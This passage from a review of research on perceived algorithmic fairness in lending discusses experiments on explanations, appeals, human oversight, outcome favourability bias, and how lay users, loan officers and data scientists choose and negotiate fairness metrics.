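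- **Explanation:** the bank either gave no reasons, or said how much each fact had counted and what would have led to an approval.
- **Human oversight:** the process was fully automatic, or an employee checked decisions when the system's confidence was low.
- **Appeal, which the researchers call contestability:** Kim could not appeal, could object and send more information to the same system, or could ask a different human to decide again.
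- **Stakes:** Kim wanted the money for a house or for a holiday.

The researchers measured informational and procedural fairness separately. Informational fairness is whether the bank gave Kim thorough, reasonable, tailored and understandable information. For procedural fairness, they asked seven questions, including whether the process was consistent and unbiased and whether Kim had a say.

Explanations raised perceived informational fairness, and the possibility of an appeal raised perceived procedural fairness. Both effects were strong, and neither differed detectably between loans for a house and loans for a holiday. The study found no evidence that human oversight affected perceived procedural fairness. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence for no effect.

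The two positive results are partly due to what the questions asked. People who have read an explanation can be expected to rate the bank's information more highly. One of the seven procedural questions also asks whether a decision can be corrected, and appeals affected that answer most. But appeals also made people feel that Kim had more of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65, depending on the kind of appeal. Both averages are still negative, so participants generally did not think that either kind gave Kim enough of a say.

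The result on human oversight seems to conflict with Mok and colleagues' finding that people rated an analyst more leniently. One difference is that their analyst made every prediction, while Kim's bank employee appeared only in uncertain cases. When Yurrita and colleagues asked for comments, 75 of the 267 participants said they wanted more human involvement, including some whose version already had an employee. But human oversight slightly lowered ratings of consistency and lack of bias, perhaps because an employee might treat people differently.

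Kim's story included no discrimination, so the experiment can't show whether explanations or appeals help people recognize it. Explanations may even hide it. In the bar exam experiment, the group given the most information was the most satisfied with the explanation, although that explanation left out the only two facts the model used. A lender could improve its score for informational fairness by giving applicants accurate but irrelevant information.

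### When the model favours the person judging it

Participants in all the experiments above judged decisions about other people. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) had participants apply for loans themselves. Each person, recruited on Mechanical Turk, played the owner of a small business, with a randomly assigned credit score and 600 coins that would count towards a bonus. An application cost 50 coins and an approval paid 100. Participants could also pay 5 coins to try to raise their credit score before applying. They had to apply once and could then stop or continue for up to nine more rounds.

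In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a red or a blue group. The fair model approved 15% of applicants with the lowest credit scores and 7 percentage points more for each higher level, up to 85%. The unfair model raised these figures by 10 points for the red group and lowered them by 10 for the blue group. After each round, participants saw separate charts for the two groups, showing how the model had treated more than 12,000 simulated applicants. This made the bias much easier to find than in the bar exam experiment.

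Participants then rated six statements about the model's fairness, for a total score of 6 to 30 points. The table shows how scores differed from those of people who had faced the fair model, after adjustment for traits such as willingness to take risks.

| Experiment | Participants | Group the model disfavoured | Group the model favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue groups, same chance of raising any credit score | 368 | −1.41 | +0.27 |
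| Low credit scores easier to raise | 328 | −0.63 | −0.06 |
| Low credit scores harder to raise | 385 | −2.14 | −0.58 |
| Groups based on participants' own gender, model favours men | 416 | −1.38 | +0.23 |

Only three of these differences, −1.41, −2.14 and −1.38, are reliably different from zero. People rated the model as less fair when it worked against them, but the favoured groups, who had the same charts, did not rate it lower. In the last experiment, men who saw a model approve men 20 percentage points more often than equally creditworthy women rated it about the same as men and women rated the fair model.

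If a bank surveyed everybody, the results would hide most of the bias. In the first experiment, the fair model scored 18.8 points on average and the unfair model 18.0, and after the same adjustment the difference could be due to chance. Even the disfavoured group gave the unfair model an average of 17 points, just below the scale's midpoint of 18.

Gemalmaz and Yin found no reliable effect of bias when low credit scores were easy to raise. They suggest that people who can improve their position compare themselves with their own past as well as with the other group. However, they did not directly test the difference between the two versions, and the uncertainty ranges for −0.63 and −2.14 overlap.

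People's credit scores also affected their ratings. In the first experiment, each extra level in a person's starting credit score raised their fairness rating by about 0.20 points. Starting seven levels higher therefore raised the rating by about 1.4 points, as much as belonging to the disfavoured group lowered it. The researchers had assigned these scores at random, so participants had not earned them.

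An earlier experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), which van Berkel and colleagues describe, found the same tendency after a single decision. Mechanical Turk workers learned whether an algorithm had judged them eligible for a special qualification, although the results were random. They rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, even when they had read that it was severely biased against certain groups. Researchers call this outcome favourability bias.

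In Gemalmaz and Yin's experiment, bias did not reliably change how often people applied for loans or tried to improve their credit scores, even though it changed how much they stood to gain. With a credit score of 600–650, a red applicant had a 67% chance of approval and gained an average of 17 coins per application, while a blue applicant with the same score had a 47% chance and lost an average of 3. Gemalmaz and Yin warn against treating equal participation as a sign that a model is fair, and note that small payments on Mechanical Turk are an imperfect substitute for real borrowing.

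### Keeping the participant's own interest out

Interviewers can avoid some of this bias by not telling participants how the model would treat them. Luo and colleagues did this with their 30 participants, who judged other applicants in old data. Yurrita and colleagues used a fictional applicant, Kim, for the same reason. They did not reveal Kim's gender or age, and they asked about only one decision.

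These precautions remove the direct benefit, but people can still sympathize with applicants who resemble them. For example, one of the 18 people who wrote their own fairness criteria said they had been rejected for being an immigrant. Such experience can bias people's judgment, but it can also help them recognize a problem that others miss. In the experiments by Gemalmaz and Yin, the people who marked the unfair model down were those it disfavoured.

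Kim was also refused in every version. This kept the outcome constant, but the results therefore cover only how people judge a refusal. An explanation that makes a refusal seem fairer might matter less after an approval, when few people ask for reasons.

Researchers could also measure the effect of self-interest by randomly telling some participants that the model would approve them and others that it would refuse them, then comparing the two groups' fairness ratings. If the ratings were similar, that would be some evidence that they reflected the model rather than participants' own results. The researchers would have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

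### What one fairness rating mixes together

People who say "fair" in these experiments are not all answering the same question.

| Researchers | What participants rated |
|---|---|
| Correll and colleagues | whether the model was fair by race and by gender, and whether it was biased or ethical overall |
| Mok and colleagues | whether each prediction was fair, then how fair the predictions were as a whole |
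| Dodge and colleagues | whether the way the software made the prediction was fair |
| van Berkel and colleagues | how fair it would be to use a particular fact |
| Yurrita and colleagues | the information given, the procedure, and fairness overall |
| Gemalmaz and Yin | six statements about the bank's AI system |

Dodge and colleagues asked about procedure, while the question from Mok and colleagues could be about the outcome, the procedure or whether the prediction was right, which their participants had just learned. Ratings of accuracy, fairness and understandability all fell when the assessor was a model, although the information was the same, so a fairness rating may partly reflect a general impression of whoever made the decision.

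Yurrita and colleagues used informational and procedural fairness scores to predict people's overall fairness rating. A one-point rise in the procedural score went with a rise of about 0.87 points in the overall rating, compared with about 0.27 for the informational score. Together, the two scores explained only 46% of the variation in that rating. The researchers did not measure outcome fairness, so some of the remaining variation may come from people's views on whether Kim should have got the loan.

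A bank can also use the separate scores to decide what to change. A low score on information suggests that it should explain its decisions, while a low score on procedure suggests that it should add an appeal. The bank couldn't tell which change to make from a low overall rating alone.

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader approach, designed for university students in Bangladesh. Its bilingual questionnaire uses realistic scenarios about ride-sharing, beauty filters, advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. It is meant to find out how people become aware of possible bias, how perceived harms and benefits affect their judgements, how those judgements vary with the service and culture, and what transparency or control people expect.

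The question about awareness would be especially useful in lending, because someone who calls a model fair may have noticed a difference between groups and accepted it, or may never have noticed it. Rasel and colleagues also point out that there is little research on how people judge different kinds of error. The loan experiment by Mok and colleagues does not fill this gap, because every mistake in it was a wrong refusal. The questionnaire would need new scenarios for loans, since views on beauty filters are unlikely to carry over.

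### What a verdict of "fair" can certify

People cannot certify that a loan model treats groups equally by looking through a few of its decisions. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, a parity ratio of 0.75, and each participant sees ten randomly chosen men and ten randomly chosen women. About 32% of participants would see at least as many women approved as men, so they would see no sign of the gap however carefully they looked. A computer with all the applications can find the gap immediately.

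Asking more people helps only if the lender knows how they respond to a biased model. If 65 of 100 people called a lender's model fair, the result might be reassuring if only 20 of 100 similar people called a deliberately biased model fair, but it would mean very little if 60 did. The lender could find out by showing another group a model with a known bias, using the same screens and questions. In the bar exam experiment, 16 of the 28 people with the least information did not mention a problem with race or gender, although the model failed every Black man.

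A judgment of "unfair" is easier for a lender to use than one of "fair", provided that people say why. If someone objects that a woman was refused while a similar man was approved, the lender can compare the two files, and may find that the objection is mistaken, like the one about the unbiased analyst. A judgment of "fair" gives the lender nothing specific to check, and it may mean only that the person liked the explanation or had a good credit score.

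Lay people's judgements matter more on questions that calculation cannot settle, such as whether a lender should consider age, whether an applicant deserves a human reviewer, or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Researchers should state the relevant facts before asking these questions. If participants know that a model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, and why, their answers show whether they think the gap is fair, regardless of whether they would have noticed it themselves.

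## Disagreement between people, and groups asked to settle it

People still disagree after thinking carefully about whether a lender should consider age, or how large a gap between groups it should accept. Taka and colleagues write that there might be "conflicting perspectives on what is considered fair". That phrase can mean that two people disagree, that one person wants incompatible things, or that a metric fails to express what a person means.

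### Three kinds of conflict

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 18 lay users which fairness metrics a credit model should meet. Each problem occurred among the participants.

Two participants disagreed about conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates among applicants who are alike on a legitimate feature such as job or credit history. Participant 6 wanted to compare managers with other managers, because mixing job types together seemed like another form of discrimination. Participant 17 thought such comparisons unfair because age affects people's credit history and employment. Suppose 80 of 100 older applicants have a long credit history, but only 20 of 100 younger ones do. A lender approves 90% of applicants with a long history and 30% of those with a short one, whatever their age, so it approves 78 older applicants and 42 younger ones. This satisfies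 the metric that participant 6 defended, but participant 17 would object to the gap even if both knew all these numbers.

Participant 17's own views also conflicted. They ranked counterfactual fairness joint first and demographic parity third, and would accept a gap of 5 points between groups' approval rates. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, as in the earlier worked example, and the lender decides only on how likely people are to repay. To keep the gap within 5 points, its approval rate for repayers can be at most 25 points higher than its rate for non-repayers. If it approves 90% of repayers, it must therefore approve at least 65% of non-repayers. Participant 17 might give up demographic parity after seeing this, which would resolve the conflict without anyone else having to be persuaded.

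A metric can also fail to capture a person's idea of fairness even when that idea is clear and consistent. Participant 18 chose conditional statistical parity because it seemed to be about "the ability of each person, regardless of their characteristics". But a lender could satisfy this metric by drawing lots among skilled workers and approving half of the men and half of the women. Participant 18's idea needs a different metric, because the lottery ignores each person's ability. Nakao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their study, where they judged people's suggestions by the parity ratio without knowing whether it matched those people's criteria.

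### What the survey of values measured

Taka and colleagues cite a survey by Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, to support the claim that people hold conflicting notions of fairness in the same context. The survey had three US samples, and the researchers analysed answers only from people who passed attention checks: 516 of 743 people in a sample matched to the census, 607 of 755 crowdworkers and 140 of 175 AI practitioners.

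Participants chose the five most important of 12 values for AI, including safety, privacy and fairness. They then rated some of the values in four situations and said which of two conflicting values developers should put first. In one situation, a bank's AI system automatically rejects thousands of loan applications.

People disagreed most when fairness conflicted with performance. Across all four situations, the sample that matched the census split almost evenly between the two. But participants tended to put fairness first in the bank scenario, and they put performance first for medical diagnosis and film recommendations.

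These answers show how much people value fairness compared with accuracy, but little about what they think fairness is. Everyone read the same definition of a fair system, as one that treats all people equally and works equally well regardless of race, gender, sexual orientation and ability. Someone who wants equal approval rates and someone who wants the bank to ignore gender could both choose "fairness". Jakesch and colleagues say they did not study how groups interpret the values.

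The survey supports the narrower claim that AI practitioners and the public have different priorities. Practitioners were more likely than the public to choose fairness among their top five values, but rated it slightly less important in particular situations. Politics accounts for part of the difference. About 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the census-matched sample, and liberals were more likely to put fairness before performance. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to do so. All the personal characteristics and situations together explained only 8% of the variation in answers to this question, so most of the disagreement was between people with similar recorded characteristics. According to the text, crowdworkers were less likely than the public to favour performance, but the regression indicates the opposite,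 so this result is unclear.

The survey also asked people to weigh fairness against privacy, explaining that treating everyone equally might require collecting more sensitive data. This matters for lending because a bank can't check whether it refuses women more often than men without knowing applicants' gender. Most people put privacy first, though this preference was weakest for the bank. None of the metrics would reveal the conflict in a person who wants equal treatment but also wants the bank to know as little as possible.

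### Eighteen people and eight metrics

Studies in which people choose between definitions give better evidence of conflicting ideas of fairness. The 18 participants in *EARN Fairness* were decision subjects aged 18 to 47. Each spent an hour in a one-on-one session with a researcher, using a tool that explained eight fairness metrics with charts and individual applicants from the German Credit dataset. The researchers limited the protected and sensitive features to gender, foreign-worker status and age (under 25, or 25 and over).

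Participants ranked their three favourite metrics, set thresholds and gave reasons. Seven put conditional statistical parity first, six counterfactual fairness, five consistency, one equal opportunity and one equalized odds. Two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first, so they are counted under both. Nobody put demographic parity first, and only two people had it in their top three.

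People often had sensible reasons for choosing different metrics. Those who chose conditional statistical parity thought that jobs, savings and credit history should count. Supporters of counterfactual fairness said that age or gender should have no effect on the decision, and some liked that it is easy to calculate. Those who favoured consistency wanted to compare themselves with similar applicants, but five people worried that nobody could define "similar" without bias. Participant 2 doubted that counterfactual fairness achieved much. The model gave protected features almost no weight, so changing someone's age made hardly any difference, yet a gap between age groups remained.

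Participants also had to decide whether to check fairness for one trait at a time or for groups defined by a combination of traits, such as young women, an approach called subgroup fairness. Thirteen preferred subgroup fairness, four preferred single traits, and one said it depended on the context. Participant 9, who preferred single traits, thought that a test of gender equality should compare only men and women.

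People who chose the same metrics could still disagree about how strictly to apply them. Participants 10, 11 and 16 had identical rankings, but their thresholds for gaps between subgroups were 10%, 20% and 5%, respectively. Across all 18 people, these thresholds ranged from 0% to 32%. Luo and colleagues report that no two people set the same three thresholds, but in their data participants 11 and 14 did.

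### How three teams reached agreement

The researchers then formed three teams of six, but one person did not attend, so the third team had five members. Each team had an hour to agree unanimously on a metric or combination of metrics. The researchers stayed out of the discussion but had a points-based vote ready in case a team could not agree.

| Team | How it decided | What it agreed |
|---|---|---|
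| 1 | majority votes, then a compromise | conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness if someone complains |
| 2 | a failed vote, then a compromise | conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness and consistency |
| 3 | a debate between two sides | counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity for subgroups |

Team 1 voted for subgroups and dropped the least popular metrics. The team was then split between counterfactual fairness (participants 7, 11 and 12) and conditional statistical parity (participants 4, 5 and 8). Participant 7 asked whether it was fair to refuse one of two people with the same income because the other belonged to a disadvantaged group. Participant 8 thought group fairness was better for society and said of the alternative, "I'm selfish, I will go with individual fairness". Participant 8 then proposed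 using the group test first and keeping the individual one for complaints.

In team 2, everyone presented their choices, but nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the members would accept only a unanimous result. Participant 17 broke the deadlock by proposing conditional statistical parity followed by individual fairness. Five people wanted counterfactual fairness for the individual part, while participant 15 wanted consistency as well, so the team included both.

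In team 3, two people did most of the arguing. Participant 18 defended conditional statistical parity, while participant 10 wanted to exclude the influence of protected features first, saying "You eliminate the bias first and then you think about employment". The team agreed to follow that order. Participant 3, who was absent, had also ranked conditional statistical parity first, and might have made the split three against three.

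Several participants accepted team agreements that differed from their private rankings. In team 1, participant 12 supported counterfactual fairness although it was not among their three choices. In team 2, participant 2 gave up equalized odds and accepted counterfactual fairness, which they had doubted, and participant 17 proposed a metric whose comparisons they had called unfair. In team 3, participants 9 and 18 accepted that their preferred metric would come second. All four people who wanted to test one trait at a time were in teams that chose to test subgroups.

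Some of them may have been persuaded. People said they understood the metrics better after discussing them, and participant 11 realized only during the discussion how hard it would be to explain consistency to applicants. The recordings show what people accepted, but the researchers do not report asking them privately afterwards whether they had changed their minds.

### What the agreements left out

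The teams did not decide what to do when their chosen metrics conflict. Suppose a model that never uses gender approves 50 of 100 male managers and 35 of 100 female managers. It passes the counterfactual test for gender but fails conditional statistical parity. Team 1 starts with the group test, so the bank might lower the cut-off for women until it approves 50 of them too. If a man who narrowly missed the men's cut-off then complains, the counterfactual test will show that he would have got the loan as a woman. If the bank approves all such men, the gap opens again. Team 3 would start by keeping gender out of the decision, and would then have to close the 15-point gap another way or accept it. Participant 7 had complained that under group metrics "we have to give more credits to females", but the compromise didn't address this.

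The agreements also include no thresholds. Six participants in team 1 approved the same metrics but had privately set different limits. If the largest gap between subgroups were 15 points, participants 5, 11 and 12 would have called the model fair by their own limits, and participants 4, 7 and 8 would have called it unfair.

There may also be too few applicants to use the approach the teams agreed on. Three traits with two values each make eight subgroups. Dividing those by a feature with four values, such as type of job, makes 32 cells, with an average of about six of the 200 test applicants in each. One different decision in a cell of six changes its approval rate by 17 points, more than the gap that 11 of the 18 participants would accept. Team 3 reduced the problem by insisting only on age and gender, but this made foreign-worker status optional.

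The tool left out some notions of fairness. It had no test of affordability and no way to forbid the model from using a feature, so anyone who cared most about either had to adopt someone else's metric before the negotiation began.

### Loan officers, data scientists and applicants

Professionals disagree too, and their jobs seem to influence what they look for. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (*Towards Responsible AI*, 2022) held separate online workshops in 2020 with six loan officers and six data scientists at an Italian bank. Each group met twice for two hours and discussed 1,000 real loan applications.

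The loan officers mostly considered individual applicants and whether they could afford the loan. One asked, "Why should I receive a different result if I can afford something?" The data scientists preferred group metrics and avoided individual fairness, perhaps because it seemed subjective. One asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?" Five of the lay users in *EARN Fairness* had the same worry about consistency.

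Loan officers also differed among themselves. One said lenders penalized foreign applicants. Another thought the higher approval rate for citizens was "nothing unusual", since they usually earn more. Both groups thought it unfair for AI to use gender or citizenship. The officers found age harder to judge, because young people have had little time to build a credit history and older people may not live long enough to repay a long loan. One officer pointed out that staff in a small town have information about customers that a model lacks.

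The lay users' ideas of fairness resemble the loan officers' more than the data scientists'. Half of the 18 put an individual fairness metric first, and most of the others wanted to take finances or employment into account. But the comparison is rough, since the professionals talked freely while the lay users chose from a list. The bank workshops also kept the two professions apart, so they can't show whether loan officers and data scientists would have agreed.

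Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025), in *Negotiating AI fairness*, compared the views of computer scientists, social scientists and lay people. They interviewed 29 experts in 2023, 17 from the social sciences and 10 from computer science. They also collected 171 complete survey responses and ran six workshops with 59 participants. For the survey and workshops, they worked with organizations that support people at risk of discrimination, such as migrants and ethnic minorities. Five of the workshops dealt with finance.

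One of the experts, who had run workshops on AI in finance, reported that lenders wanted a system to be systematic, while clients wanted it to be compassionate and consider their circumstances. This is one person's secondhand account, but choosing a fairness metric would not settle the conflict it describes. A bank that makes exceptions for hardship will treat similar applicants differently unless it specifies in advance which hardships count.

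Gibin and colleagues also found that lay people wanted flexibility, which the experts did not raise. Computer scientists cared about robustness, a system's ability to keep working in unexpected conditions, which lay people tended to overlook. Lay people also disagreed with one another depending on their own position. A migrant expected a lower rating than an otherwise identical person, while another respondent said, "I feel OK, because I am an educated white young male".

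In the finance case, participants ranked four quantities that a model could equalize between groups: the share of people approved, the share of good applicants approved, the share of bad applicants refused, and accuracy. They preferred equalizing the share of good applicants approved, which is called equal opportunity. Only one person in *EARN Fairness* put that metric first, but the two studies offered very different lists of metrics. Gibin and colleagues offered only comparisons between groups, so anyone who preferred counterfactual fairness or consistency had to choose something else.

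### An ethical guide before the choice

If people disagree because they haven't thought through who benefits, a guide might bring them closer together. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested a guide in a Zurich laboratory with 109 participants, whose average age was 23. All had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so they don't represent the public well. The task was about an employment agency that gives Black and white job seekers places in a coaching programme, not about loans.

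Fifty-four participants chose one of four metrics directly. The other 55 answered two questions that determined their metric. They first chose one of three options for which job seekers benefit from coaching. They then said whether everyone deserves the same benefit on average or whether the comparison should include only people who would find a job afterwards.

The guide led more people to equal opportunity. By the published totals, 31 of the 55 people with the guide ended up there, compared with 17 of the 54 without it. But three of the six possible pairs of answers lead to equal opportunity, so people answering at random would get there half the time, and the actual share of 56% is not reliably different from that. Kandul and colleagues acknowledge that the answers could reflect either indifference or strong preferences that happened to divide evenly.

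The guide shifted the disagreement rather than resolving it: participants now split 31 to 24 on who deserves help. That could still be useful, because people can argue about who deserves help more easily than about formulas.

People who chose different metrics also rated the same decisions differently. Participants calculated the gap between Black and white job seekers on their chosen metric, then rated the fairness of the agency's decisions out of 7. Those who chose accuracy, where the gap was 5 points, gave an average score of 4.2. Those who chose the share of all job seekers who got a place and then a job, where the gap was 23 points, gave an average of 2.5. Participants chose their own metrics, so the difference in scores may partly reflect other differences between the groups.

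### Votes, negotiation, separate models and experts

A lender has to make one decision about each application even if the public holds several views, and each way of reaching that decision from those views treats minorities differently.

Voting is quick and works with thousands of people. Luo and colleagues suggest giving three points to a person's first choice, two to the second and one to the third. Among their 18 participants, conditional statistical parity wins with 36 points, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. Fifteen people had the winner on their lists. But the points show how many people like a metric, not why others object to it. Participant 17's argument that age affects credit history would not affect the scores, even if it were correct.

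The metric a group chooses also depends on how it settles disagreement. Consistency received more points than counterfactual fairness, but all three teams adopted counterfactual fairness and only team 2 kept consistency.

Negotiation lets people in a minority try to persuade the others, and requiring unanimity gives them a veto. Participant 15 got team 2 to include consistency in its agreement, although five teammates hadn't asked for it. This made the list of tests longer, which makes it more likely that some will conflict. Negotiation also favours confident speakers, as it did in team 3. Gibin and colleagues argue that it tends to favour whoever has more power, and a bank would have much more than its applicants. None of the three teams included anyone from a bank.

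Separate models for each person, like those Taka and colleagues trained, preserve minority views better than pooled marks. But if a lender used them to decide loans, two identical applicants could get different answers depending on whose model assessed them. Letting applicants choose a model would not help. If ten models each approved 60 of 100 applicants but differed over some of them, more than 60 people would find one that approved them. A lender could instead use the models to find the applications on which their decisions differ, and have staff review those.

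An expert can decide quickly, explain the decision and be held responsible for it. But the choice of expert may determine the answer. At the Italian bank, a data scientist would probably have picked a group metric, and a loan officer a check on affordability. Lay minorities would have no say unless the expert consulted them. An expert can also protect people whom a majority overlooks. For example, Team 3 made foreign-worker status optional, but a lawyer or regulator could insist on testing it.

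People can also leave part of the decision to those affected. Kiva, a US non-profit, lets individuals lend small sums to borrowers around the world and recommends loans to these lenders. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) ran workshops with nine Kiva employees, who were deciding which loans to show, not which to approve. One employee worried about "playing God" by telling lenders what was fair, and suggested letting them choose between Kiva's recommendations and their own search. Another proposed rotating loans through the best positions, as a farmers' market rotates its stalls.

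Rotation works for Kiva because every borrower can have a turn at the top of the page. A bank can't rotate approvals, but it could adapt the first idea by letting applicants choose between an automated decision and a human one. Each Kiva workshop agreed on three signs of fairness to monitor, but participants could not work out how to combine them into one judgement. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues want these measures to help staff discuss their differences, and do not expect full agreement.

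### Whether a small group's agreement settles the conflict

The teams in *EARN Fairness* show that lay users can discuss metrics without an expert directing them and agree on wording. This does not show that they resolved their conflict. They agreed on a combination of metrics in general, but the disputed cases, such as the man who narrowly missed the cut-off, would arise only when a bank applied it. The teams also had to agree unanimously within an hour, which encourages people to add a metric instead of continuing to argue.

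The researchers had deliberately spread people with similar preferences across the three teams, so each began with a similar mixture of views. This may be why all three arrived at nearly the same pair of metrics. A team of six people who all favoured conditional statistical parity would probably have agreed on something else.

A stronger test would give each team 20 applications for which its members' private choices lead to different decisions. After the negotiation, each member would say privately whether they accepted the decision on each applicant. If participant 17 still objected to the refusal of younger applicants, the team would have agreed on which metrics to report but would still disagree about age. The researchers could then ask loan officers and people the model had refused, none of whom took part in the negotiation, whether they accepted the same decisions.
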